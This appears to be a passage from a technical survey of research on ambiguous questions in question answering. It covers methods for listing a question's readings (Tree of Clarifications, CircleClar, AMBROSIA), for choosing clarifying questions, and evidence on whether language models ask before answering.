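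Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Clarifications*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 with five worked examples instead of specially trained models. Their example question, "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?", leaves open both the kind of medal and whether the summer or winter Games count. Their program searches Wikipedia with two search systems, and GPT-3 reads the most relevant passages and writes two to five disambiguated questions with answers. The program then repeats the process on each new question, ranking the passages again, so a question about gold medals can branch into summer and winter versions. The program stops when it has ten valid questions, reaches a maximum depth, or fails to expand the tree three times in a row.

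Branches tend to drift from the original question. For "Who will host the next world cup 2022?", the program produced a question about the 2018 tournament with the answer Russia, which is correct but irrelevant. To prune such branches, the program gives GPT-3 the original question, the new answer and the passage it came from, and prompts it to check whether the answer could be right for the original question. Across the test questions, removing duplicates cut the number of rewrites from 12,838 to 10,598, and this check cut it to 4,239. The F1 of the answers rose from 41% to 59%. That score measures whether the remaining answers are right, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 rejected any genuine readings.

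Most of the improvement came from the search. On ASQA, GPT-3 alone scored 24.2 for the short answers contained in its paragraphs. A single round of search and rewriting raised the score to 31.1, the tree to 32.4, and pruning to 33.7. Without either search system, the single round scored 25.6.

Tree of Clarifications tries to split every question without first deciding whether it needs splitting, and a clear question often yields duplicates or irrelevant rewrites. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a question as clear when every attempt to split it fails or is pruned. Their experiments couldn't test this because they used ASQA, which contains only ambiguous questions.

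### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

A model that has learned about only one of a question's readings gives consistent answers, so detectors that look for disagreement miss the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* therefore defines two kinds of ambiguity. Its running example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A question's *world ambiguity* is the number of different correct answers it has, here at least two. Its *model ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a particular model can produce. That number is two for a model trained on text about both films and one for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film.

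W(x) is the set of correct answers to question x, and M(x) is the set of answers in W(x) to which the model gives more than a negligible probability. M(x) therefore excludes invented answers, even those the model repeats often. To measure M(x), the researchers had each model answer every disambiguated question in their datasets ten times. They counted an answer as one the model could produce if at least nine of the ten responses matched the reference. Larger models could produce more of the answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number of answers per question in AmbigQA.

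Model ambiguity is more useful to measure for a chatbot, because asking users which reading they meant helps little if the chatbot can answer only one. For someone choosing questions for an oracle AI, world ambiguity matters more. The question about the snake is ambiguous even if the model has never encountered the second film, and an automatic scorer might use that film's answer.

### What counts as a clarification

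*What Is a Clarification?* uses the word "clarification" for a disambiguated question and sets three requirements.

- *Uniqueness*: a clarification has exactly one correct answer. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" qualifies.
- *Faithfulness*: that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" is clear but fails, because Mowgli isn't the snake.
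- *Answer equivalence*: clarifications with the same answer count as the same clarification. Rewording the 1967 version to mention Kaa, the snake's name, changes nothing.

Together these give a one-to-one correspondence between answers and classes of equivalent clarifications. The proof maps each class to the answer its members share. Uniqueness guarantees that this answer exists, and faithfulness guarantees that it belongs to W(x). Two different classes can't share an answer, because answer equivalence would have merged them. The proof also assumes that every answer in W(x) has at least one valid clarification, so every answer has a class.

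The proof is short because the third requirement defines a class by its answer. As a result, an unrelated question can count as a valid clarification. Holloway was also Disney's first voice of Winnie-the-Pooh, so "Who was Disney's first voice of Winnie-the-Pooh?" has one answer, and that answer is correct for the snake question. The Pooh question therefore satisfies all three requirements. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but report that it doesn't happen in practice because their program writes each clarification from the original question and the answer together. The definition also merges any two readings that have the same answer. In a question about the year the Harry Potter film came out, the premiere and the cinema release would form one class.

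### The CircleClar loop

CircleClar, the method in *What Is a Clarification?*, uses this correspondence to estimate M(x). If an answer belongs to a real reading, the model should be able to write a clarification for that reading and then reach the same answer again. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models whose internals are private.

CircleClar first has the model list all plausible answers to the original question six times, and another language model groups answers that mean the same thing. For each group, the model then writes one clarification that should lead to that answer, with instructions not to include the answer itself. The model answers the clarification ten times, and CircleClar keeps the group's answer if it is the most frequent and makes up at least 60% of the ten.

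The table shows how a run on the *Jungle Book* question might go. The counts are invented, and so is the inclusion of a third candidate, Phil Harris, who voiced the bear in the 1967 film.

| Candidate | Clarification | Ten new answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film? | Holloway 10 | Kept |
| Scarlett Johansson | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | Johansson 9, another actress 1 | Kept |
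| Phil Harris | Who voiced the snake in Disney's first version? | Holloway 10 | Dropped |

The loop drops Harris because no faithful clarification leads to him. But if the model had written "Who voiced the bear in the 1967 film?", it would have answered "Phil Harris" ten times and kept a wrong answer. Returning to the same answer tests whether the clarified question has a unique answer, but the loop relies on the model following its instructions to keep that question faithful to the original. The pruning step in Tree of Clarifications tests faithfulness directly by comparing the answer with the original question, so combining the two checks might catch such errors.

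### How much of the list CircleClar recovers

The researchers tested CircleClar on the 100 questions of AmbigQA-HQ, their hand-checked set, and on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They used two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Answer-set F1 measures how closely the estimated list matches M(x), and exact match is the share of questions for which the two are identical.

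They compared it with simpler alternatives. One asks the model once to list all plausible answers, and another collects 50 separate answers. A third adapts input clarification ensembling, the previous section's technique of answering several clarified versions of a question, to return every answer above a probability threshold. They chose that threshold separately for each model and dataset to give the highest F1, which slightly favours this alternative.

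| Questions and model | CircleClar, F1 | CircleClar, exact match | One list, F1 | One list, exact match | Clarification ensembling, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA-HQ, GPT-5.4-mini | 74.1% | 54.0% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 63.9% |
| AmbigQA-HQ, GPT-5.5 | 68.9% | 35.0% | 68.5% | 35.0% | 77.9% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 46.6% | 27.6% | 38.3% | 12.3% | 55.2% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 19.9% | 46.9% | 16.8% | 69.0% |

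CircleClar had the highest F1 with both Qwen3 models on both sets of questions. On AmbigQA with the larger Qwen3 model, it reached an F1 of 46.3% and an exact match of 35.0%, against 24.5% and 7.4% for a single list. With GPT-5.5, clarification ensembling beats CircleClar on both sets, and a single list does practically as well as CircleClar on AmbigQA-HQ. For a question with five candidates, CircleClar needs 61 responses from the model (6 lists, 5 clarifications and 50 answers), compared with one for a single list, and it also has to group and compare the answers.

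Precision and recall on AmbigQA-HQ help to explain the pattern.

| Model | CircleClar, precision | CircleClar, recall | Ensembling, precision | Ensembling, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 79.6% | 39.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.8% | 73.7% | 54.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.9% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 78.5% | 84.8% |

Small models propose many wrong answers, so a step that removes wrong answers helps them most. GPT-5.5 proposes few wrong answers but has difficulty finding all the right ones. Ensembling has the model write out different readings of the question before it answers, which may produce more of the right answers than asking for a list.

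Recall is inflated for small models because, by convention, it is set to 100% when M(x) is empty, which happens when the model can produce none of the reference answers to a question.

### Why the loop cannot find a missing reading

The second half of the loop only deletes candidates, so it cannot raise recall. Suppose a question has five correct answers and the model lists three of them plus two wrong ones. Precision and recall are both 60%. Deleting only the two wrong answers raises precision to 100% and F1 to 75%, but recall stays at 60%. Deleting a correct answer by mistake lowers recall. In the experiments, the check raised precision in nearly every setting, usually with little loss of recall.

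CircleClar cannot check a reading that is missing from all six lists, even if the model could answer it when someone spelled it out. For example, Kaa also speaks in a 1989 Japanese television series, which the paper's example leaves out, and CircleClar can test that performer only if the model proposes them. Going from one list to six improved the GPT models' F1 on AmbigQA-HQ but lowered it for the Qwen3 models, whose extra lists added more wrong answers than the check removed.

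The check can also pass a wrong answer. A model that has learned the wrong name for the 2016 snake will give that name every time, so a repeated answer isn't necessarily correct.

The score has a larger problem for anyone who wants a complete list. It uses M(x) as the reference, so readings the model can't answer don't count as missed. If a question has four readings and the model can answer two, a list of those two scores 100%. *What Is a Clarification?* argues that M(x) is the right target for deciding how a model should respond. For screening an oracle's questions, though, the figures in the tables are best read as upper limits on completeness.

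CircleClar also scores a question's ambiguity by counting the answers on its final list. The researchers report that this score predicts model ambiguity better overall than four other detectors, most of which did little better than guessing. In that test, a question with two readings counts as clear if the model can answer only one of them.

The results on 100 AmbigQA questions labelled clear are more directly useful for designing a filter. M(x) has at most one answer for these questions, so any list with two or more entries is a false alarm and can't be an exact match. CircleClar matched exactly on 84% of them with GPT-5.5 and 80% with GPT-5.4-mini, so its false alarm rates were at most 16% and 20%. With the two Qwen3 models, the upper limit is about a third. The true rates are lower if some of the mismatches were single wrong answers.

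### Readings written as database queries

Deciding whether two answers in ordinary language mean the same thing takes judgement, and CircleClar uses a language model to do it. The comparison is easier in a formal language such as SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A SQL query specifies exactly which columns to return, from which tables, and which conditions the rows must meet, so it gives the same result each time it runs on the same data.

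*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) defines ambiguity by query results, without appealing to meaning. A question is ambiguous for a given database if it can be translated into at least two queries whose results differ in more than layout. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions on 846 small databases, covering subjects such as banking and health. A language model generated the databases, and people wrote the questions and their readings.

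The questions have three types of ambiguity. The last column of the table shows which reading Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, preferred when it translated at least one reading correctly.

| Type | Example | Readings | Preferred reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What activities does each gym offer? | Activities that all gyms share; a separate list for each gym | Separate lists: 83.5% |
| Attachment | Writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts | Both groups have such contracts; only the editors do | Both groups: 98.2% |
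| Vagueness | Who issued CD Special? | The bank; the branch; both | One of the two alone: 83.5% |

Each reading must return a result from the data, and the results must differ. Suppose one gym offers yoga and spinning and another offers yoga and boxing. The first reading returns yoga, the only activity both gyms offer, and the second returns four pairs of gym and activity. Saparina and Lapata ran the queries to confirm that both conditions held.

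Models from 2024 did badly. Llama 3 70B had the best recall, finding 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions when told that there might be several. It found every reading for only 1.9% of these questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Translating questions into queries was part of the problem, since Llama produced the right query for only 65% of the questions that spelled out a single reading.

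Tests on 96 AMBROSIA questions in *What Is a Clarification?* suggest that listing a question's readings remains difficult. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the exact set of readings for 26% of the questions with CircleClar and 28% with a single list. GPT-5.5 recovered it for about 12% with either method. These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is weaker, because each model's reference set contains only the readings that model can translate reliably.

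### Generating the readings before the queries

In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) use a language model to write out the readings of a question in ordinary language, then a second model to translate each reading into SQL. For "return the rating of each hotel", the readings could be the number of stars, the guests' review scores, or both. A program then runs the queries and keeps one for each distinct result.

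The first model tends to write only the most obvious readings. Saparina and Lapata therefore trained an "infilling" model that receives the question and the list so far, and either adds the missing readings or outputs a sentence stating that all interpretations are covered. To build its training data, they ran queries and counted a reading as missing if the results of its correct query matched none of the results from the first list.

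They trained it on AmbiQT, where the ambiguity comes mainly from near-synonymous column and table names, and tested it on both AmbiQT and AMBROSIA. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which each method found at least one correct query, and the share for which it found every correct query.

| Method | AmbiQT, at least one | AmbiQT, all | AMBROSIA, at least one | AMBROSIA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
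| Prompt for several queries directly | 62.3% | 12.3% | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| Model trained to write queries directly | 82.1% | 63.2% | 38.0% | 0.4% |
| Readings first | 81.8% | 26.0% | 81.9% | 16.9% |
| Readings first, then infilling | 92.3% | 53.2% | 84.4% | 18.8% |

Some of the large jump on AMBROSIA probably comes from a better translator rather than from writing the readings first. The methods that write readings first used a 32-billion-parameter code model for the translation, while the direct methods used an 8-billion-parameter general model throughout.

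Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem because both use the same translator. Infilling doubled the share of complete lists on AmbiQT, where the missing readings resembled those in its training data. On AMBROSIA, which has different kinds of ambiguity, it added only two percentage points. Apparently, a model can learn which readings tend to be missing for a particular kind of question without learning to find missing readings in general.

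Infilling can only add readings. Saparina and Lapata consider this acceptable because users can ignore irrelevant ones. But an automatic filter would reject a clear question if infilling added an invalid reading.

### What a formal query settles

Once a reading is written as a query, the query determines its answer on a given database, so a program can test whether two readings return different results without judging their wording. But two queries can return the same results on the current data and still mean different things. If every writer in the database has a work-for-hire contract, both readings of the question about writers and editors return the same people. The results differ once someone adds a writer with another kind of contract.

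*AskWise* (2026) measures how the method of removing duplicate queries affects the share of readings recovered. Two language models proposed up to four queries for each of 155 questions, and a program removed duplicates by comparing the queries' results, either on the original database alone or on both the original and a modified copy. Using both databases raised the average share of reference readings recovered by 8.7 percentage points for one model and 10.0 for the other, and precision barely changed. The models had already proposed the additional readings, but the comparison on the original database alone had removed them as duplicates.

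Conversely, queries with the same meaning can return tables of different shapes, for instance when one includes an extra column. CircleClar therefore used a language model to compare queries and results together, and instructed it not to treat queries as equivalent just because their results matched. Using formal queries reduced the need for judgement about meaning but didn't remove it.

Translating a question into a query can still introduce errors. A query that returns star ratings is exact, but it doesn't show whether the asker wanted star ratings or guest reviews. A person or model still has to think of both readings before there are two queries to compare. Writing a query also forces choices that the asker may never have considered, such as how to count rows with missing values. AMBROSIA deliberately leaves these choices out.

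Questions about the future have no data to query yet, but a designer could borrow the idea of the modified database and compare readings across possible outcomes. In the summer of 2001, "Will the Harry Potter film come out this year?" could have referred to the premiere or the cinema release. The two readings would have had the same answer if both events had gone ahead as planned, but different answers if the premiere had stayed in November and the cinema release had slipped to January. The question was therefore ambiguous at the time, even though the two readings turned out to agree.

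## Writing a clarifying question

A program that has listed a question's possible meanings still has to determine which one the user meant. Tanjim and colleagues divide methods for handling ambiguity into three types: rewriting the question using the earlier conversation, giving a long answer that covers every meaning, and asking the user.

A clarifying question is useful only if the user's reply picks one reading of the original question. "Do you mean the London premiere or the cinema release?" distinguishes two readings of the Harry Potter question, but "Are you asking about Harry Potter?" doesn't, because every user would say yes. Each option should also meet the uniqueness and faithfulness requirements of *What Is a Clarification?*.

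### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how well a clarifying question divides the readings. It is the entropy over the readings before the reply minus the average entropy that remains after it. If R is the reading the user means and A is the reply,

gain = H(R) − Σ p(a) H(R | A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible replies and p(a) is the probability of each.

Suppose the Harry Potter question has four equally likely readings: the film's premiere, its cinema release, and the British and American editions of the novel. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking "Do you mean the film?" leaves two equally likely readings whether the user says yes or no, so 1 bit remains and the gain is 1 bit. A question that names all four readings leaves no uncertainty and gains 2 bits. If the question is "Do you mean the cinema release?", a quarter of users say yes, which leaves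 one reading, and three quarters say no, which leaves three readings, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. On average 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

The table's last column shows how often a program would then answer the right reading if it picked at random from those left.

| Clarifying question | Entropy left | Gain | Right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 0 | 25% |
| Do you mean the cinema release? | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 50% |
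| Do you mean the film? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Premiere, cinema release, British edition or American edition? | 0 | 2 bits | 100% |

*CLARINET* (2024), which describes a system that asks questions to improve a search, computes the same quantity from the replies. The gain is the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy the reply would have if the reading were known. The second term is zero if each reading determines the reply. It is positive if users can't tell which option applies to them, which reduces the gain.

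Programs use information gain to choose what to ask. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) applies it to database questions, which may have several unclear parts, and asks first about the part with the highest gain. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method in which several language models answer a question before and after a simulated user's reply. The method picks the clarifying question that most reduces the entropy of their answers. Like other measures based on the spread of answers, this one also reflects the models' lack of knowledge, so a good clarifying question could score badly if the reply points to a reading the models know little about.

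Information gain also doesn't measure whether a distinction matters to the answer. If the user only wants to know the year the film came out, asking whether they mean the premiere or the cinema release settles what they meant but can't change the answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how much a reply would improve the final answer. Their program, REVOIR, has a language model guess what the user might mean and weight each guess by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts clarifying questions, simulates the replies, and estimates how good its answer would be after each one. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs a penalty for the exchange, which rises with the number of words once the messages exceed a set length.

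Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They compared it with a version that maximised information gain and with a program that kept asking questions until the entropy was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Because every question in the set is ambiguous, the test didn't measure how often REVOIR would ask for clarification when a user's query was already clear.

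### Clarifying questions in web search

Research on clarifying questions in conversation grew partly out of web search, where a query is often a single word. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset built from 198 queries in a search-engine competition. The competition's organisers had already divided each query into facets, the different things a user might want, such as books about dinosaurs for the query "dinosaur". Qulac has 762 facets, almost four per query.

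Crowd workers looked up each query in a search engine and wrote questions to distinguish its facets. Two experts removed bad and duplicate questions and added new ones for facets that needed them, leaving 2,639 questions. Other workers received a query, one facet and one clarifying question, and answered as if they were looking for that facet. This produced 10,277 question-and-answer pairs.

*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) extends Qulac into ClariQ, a dataset for a competition on clarifying questions. ClariQ also includes clear queries, and annotators rated how much each query needed clarification, from 1 for "What is average charitable donation?" to 4 for a request for information on "worm". *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports that two annotators agreed on these ratings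 with a kappa of 0.78. Predicting the ratings automatically was harder, and the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.61 on a test set of only about 60 queries.

In both datasets, a clarifying question's score depends on how it affects the search. The program adds the question and the reply to the original query, searches again, and checks whether the results match the facet the user wanted. The table shows how often the first result was relevant.

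| Clarifying question | Qulac | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| Worst available | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Chosen by the best trained program | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Best available | 38.2% | 42.8% |

A good clarifying question roughly doubles the share of searches whose first result is relevant. (The abstract of the Qulac paper reports an improvement of over 170%, but the paper's table gives 107%.) The worst question gives worse results than asking none, possibly because its words are added to the search query. If the program asks "Would you like to see some pictures?" and the user says no, the query still includes "pictures".

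The "best available" row shows what is possible in principle, because the researchers picked those questions after seeing the replies and the results. The trained programs had to choose in advance, and on ClariQ they barely improved on not asking. Their task was also harder there, because they chose from a bank of questions covering all the queries, while the Qulac program chose among questions written for the query at hand.

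### From detection to answer

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) moves from web searches to factual questions. It introduces CAmbigNQ, a set of 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, each paired with a clarifying question that names a category and lists one option per reading. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, drafted the clarifying questions from AmbigQA's disambiguated questions and six worked examples. Human editors revised 71.8% of the drafts and kept 26.7% unchanged. The researchers removed the other 1.5% because the editors judged the original questions unambiguous.

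For "When did the £20 note come out?", InstructGPT drafted a clarifying question that offered series F and series E, and an editor added a variant of series E. The edited question covers all the readings, but someone holding a £20 note may not know its series. They would have to guess, and a guess carries little information even if the options divide the readings well. The options therefore need to describe the readings in terms the user knows. The clarifying question for "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?" asks whether the user means the fourth, third or second chairman, although they have already said "current". This fault comes from AmbigQA's rewrites of questions about the present.

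The researchers divided the work into three stages, each with its own trained model. The first decides whether a question is ambiguous, the second writes a clarifying question, and the third gives an answer for each option. They tested the second and third stages on questions known to be ambiguous, then ran all three together.

| Test | What the score compares | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting ambiguity | Labels | 61.3% |
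| Writing the clarifying question | Options with the editors' options | 25.1% |
| Answering, with generated clarifying questions | Answers | 40.5% |
| Answering, with the editors' clarifying questions | Answers | 55.8% |
| All three stages together | Answers | 27.3% |

The detector was weak. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 47% of the test questions were ambiguous, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 64%, slightly higher than the detector's.

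The second stage wrote an average of two options per question, while the editors' questions in the test set have 3.4. The third stage can't answer an interpretation that the second leaves out. It also made its own errors, often giving the same answer to different options. When the clarifying questions averaged 3.7 options, it produced only 2.5 different answers.

Errors in detection lowered the pipeline's final results. On questions known to be ambiguous, the second and third stages recovered 31.1% of the reference answers, compared with 19.9% when the detector ran first. The drop is about what one would expect from the detector's recall of 60.7%, because an ambiguous question that it misses never gets a clarifying question. Another detector, which flagged a question only if a model predicted more than one answer, had a recall of 24.1%, and with it the F1 of the whole pipeline fell to 12%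 or 13%.

They also checked whether people want clarifying questions. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three annotators chose between answering a clarifying question and receiving a list of all readings with their answers. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other eight. All three annotators preferred the list in only five cases, none with more than three readings. The annotators were judging other people's questions, so the test doesn't measure the patience of someone waiting for an answer.

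### Asking only when the question is ambiguous

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) asks for clarification if it judges a question ambiguous and otherwise answers directly. Its prompt gives a language model examples of ambiguous and clear questions, and the probability the model assigns to the word "True" serves as the ambiguity score. To clarify a question, the model writes a clarifying question, receives a reply and answers using the whole conversation.

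The tests of CLAM used 200 pairs of quiz questions. Each pair has a clear question, such as one about where in England Judi Dench was born, and a version with a key detail removed, such as "Where in England was she born?" A second language model played the user. Its prompt included the clear question, so it could supply the missing detail.

To discourage needless questions, Kuhn and colleagues reduced the credit for a correct answer if the system had first asked the user to clarify a question that was already clear. In their main results, such an answer earns 0.8 points instead of 1. The table shows the scores for an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family with full credit, the standard reduction and a larger one.

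| Method | Credit 1 | Credit 0.8 | Credit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Instruct the model to ask when necessary | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Always ask | 53.5% | 48.3% | 40.4% |
| CLAM | 54.8% | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Asking for clarification raised accuracy by about 20 points, but deciding when to ask added only about one point. CLAM's main advantage is that it bothers fewer users. Its scores imply that it asked for clarification on only about 7% of the clear questions it answered correctly. This result depends on an easy detection task, because the wording shows when a pronoun has no name to refer to. Kuhn and colleagues chose such questions partly because AmbigQA's ambiguities are often subtle.

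### What simulated users hide

Kuhn and colleagues simulate the user because studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, and may need approval from an ethics board. But a simulated user that has seen the clear question always has one reading in mind and can describe it, whereas a person who asks when the £20 note came out may never have considered that there are several series.

A cooperative simulated user can also make up for a bad clarifying question. Kuhn and colleagues judged 84% of CLAM's clarifying questions on the quiz data to be correct. Some of the others repeated the original question. A simulated user that has been given the name "Judi Dench" might supply it anyway, which would raise the system's final accuracy even though its question was useless.

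The simulated user makes mistakes too. Its replies were correct about 99% of the time on the quiz questions but only 67.7% on a set of questions about two things with the same name, where it sometimes gave details that were true of both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. They call this high agreement, though the annotators disagreed with it in about one case in five, and they name testing with real users as an important next step.

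*Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) describes a simulated user trained on replies that crowd workers wrote for Qulac and ClariQ. Its replies should sound more human, but the workers were each given a facet and told to imagine that they wanted it. The simulated user therefore can't represent people who are unsure what they are looking for.

### Why the scores disagree

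Researchers score clarifying questions by comparing them with a reference question, by asking people to rate them, or by measuring how much they improve the final result. The scores can differ because each method can give a high score to a question that does not distinguish between the possible interpretations of the original question, or a low score to one that does.

Comparison with a reference penalises differences in wording. For the African Union question, a model in the CAmbigNQ experiments offered the options 2017 and 2012, the years in which the fourth and third chairmen took office. These options identify the same readings, arguably more clearly, but were scored as wrong. Similarity measures also give conflicting results. The generated questions scored 7.9 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and 88.9 on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the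 words. When the researchers supplied the correct answers to the model that wrote the questions, its options improved and BLEU almost doubled, but BERTScore rose by less than a point.

Human raters can recognise a good question in any wording and object to questions that an automatic score would accept. In the ConvAI3 competition, users were to rate relevance and naturalness separately. Aliannejadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who types "Zurich zoo" and wants to know how many elephants it has. The system asks whether the user wants the opening hours, then whether they want the number of elephants. The second question is relevant, and the reply settles what the user wants, but the conversation is unnatural because the system is guessing one possibility at a time.

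In their later study, Aliannejadi and colleagues also compared human judgement with search results. Annotators looked at 120 pairs of conversations from two systems and preferred the clarifying questions of the system with better search results in 56% of the pairs. Aliannejadi and colleagues take this as support for their automatic scores, but if annotators had chosen at random, one system or the other would have won a majority at least that large roughly a fifth of the time.

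The effect on the final answer is closest to what users care about, but it also depends on the answering model. If that model gives the same answer whichever option the user chooses, even a perfect clarifying question will not improve the answer. To test the clarifying question itself, a researcher could assign each reading of the original question to a different person, show them all the same clarifying question, and check whether their replies differ. Qulac's workers replied in nearly this way, each assigned one facet, so its data could be used to estimate information gain directly.

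### A test with real users

None of these scores measure what the user does with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people, half of whom answered two clarifying questions before receiving a response. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements, such as installation within a week. One of the three responses met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. The researchers prepared the questions and responses in advance, so both groups saw text of the same quality.

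| Measure | Without clarifying questions | With clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered clarifying questions were also more satisfied with the assistant and more willing to accept its responses. Their acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and flawed responses, so they were not clearly worse at telling the two apart.

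Part of the increase may be justified. The responses followed the preferences that participants had stated, while the other group received randomly chosen options and so had more reasons to ask for changes. But preferences don't easily explain why participants who had answered clarifying questions pointed out only 23% of the errors on topics they had been asked about, compared with 37% of those on the remaining topic. Answering a question about a topic seems to have made them less likely to notice a mistake there. The study covered shopping and planning, so the effect may differ for factual questions with two readings.

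## Whether language models ask before they answer

The systems in the previous section asked clarifying questions because their designers had instructed or trained them to. In most tests, language models without such instructions or training answer the question instead of asking for clarification.

### The same questions, answered and judged

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie gave ten language models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 labelled ambiguous by annotators and 425 labelled clear. In one run the models responded to the questions, and in another they judged whether each was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked whether each response from the first run was an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The ten models are fairly old. The main text names two Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models, so it isn't certain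 which versions Su and Cardie tested.

| Model | Ambiguous, judged ambiguous | Clear, judged ambiguous | Ambiguous, model asked | Clear, model asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
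| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o judged 80% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked for clarification on only three of the 575. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, and Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without acting on it.

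The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. GPT-4o also judged 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. On average, the ten models judged 62% of the ambiguous questions and 49% of the clear ones ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two. The prompt probably contributes to this bias toward calling questions ambiguous, because it defines a clear question as one that cannot reasonably be interpreted in several ways, and few questions meet that standard. GPT-4o called 65% of AmbigQA's disambiguated rewrites ambiguous. In contrast, GPT-4 called almost everything clear.

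Errors in AmbigQA's labels can't account for so many false alarms, since Lee and colleagues disputed only 1.4% of the clear labels they checked.

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. The exceptions were GPT-4 (92.0%), Claude Sonnet (92.7%) and Qwen2.5-7B (85.7%), and when these three did not answer, they mostly did not ask a clarifying question either. Qwen2.5-7B never refused and asked a clarifying question in only 0.3% of cases, so about 14% of its responses were not answers, refusals or clarifying questions.

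GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals, so at least 99% should count as plain answers. But it put only 91.7% in that category. Errors of this size make small differences between models hard to interpret, but the labels would have to be far worse to miss frequent clarifying questions.

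Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it asked about clear questions as often as ambiguous ones, so its requests don't show which questions are ambiguous. The lack of a request from any of these models doesn't show that a question is clear either, so a designer couldn't admit a question to an oracle just because the model had answered it without asking.

### What retrieved passages change

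Su and Cardie repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages added to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions became even rarer, with Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions falling from 4.9% to 2.4% and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

The passages made the models better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but also less likely to ask. The gap between how often a model flagged ambiguous questions and how often it flagged clear ones widened for nine of the ten models, and the average gap grew from 12 to 21 points. GPT-4o flagged fewer ambiguous questions with passages (62% instead of 80%), but its false alarms on clear questions fell much further, from 62% to 36%. Su and Cardie report that the passages did little for the models' judgements of ambiguity, since six of the ten caught fewer ambiguous questions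 with them, but that count leaves out the clear questions. The results with passages are stronger evidence for their main claim than the results without them.

### Does training reward direct answers?

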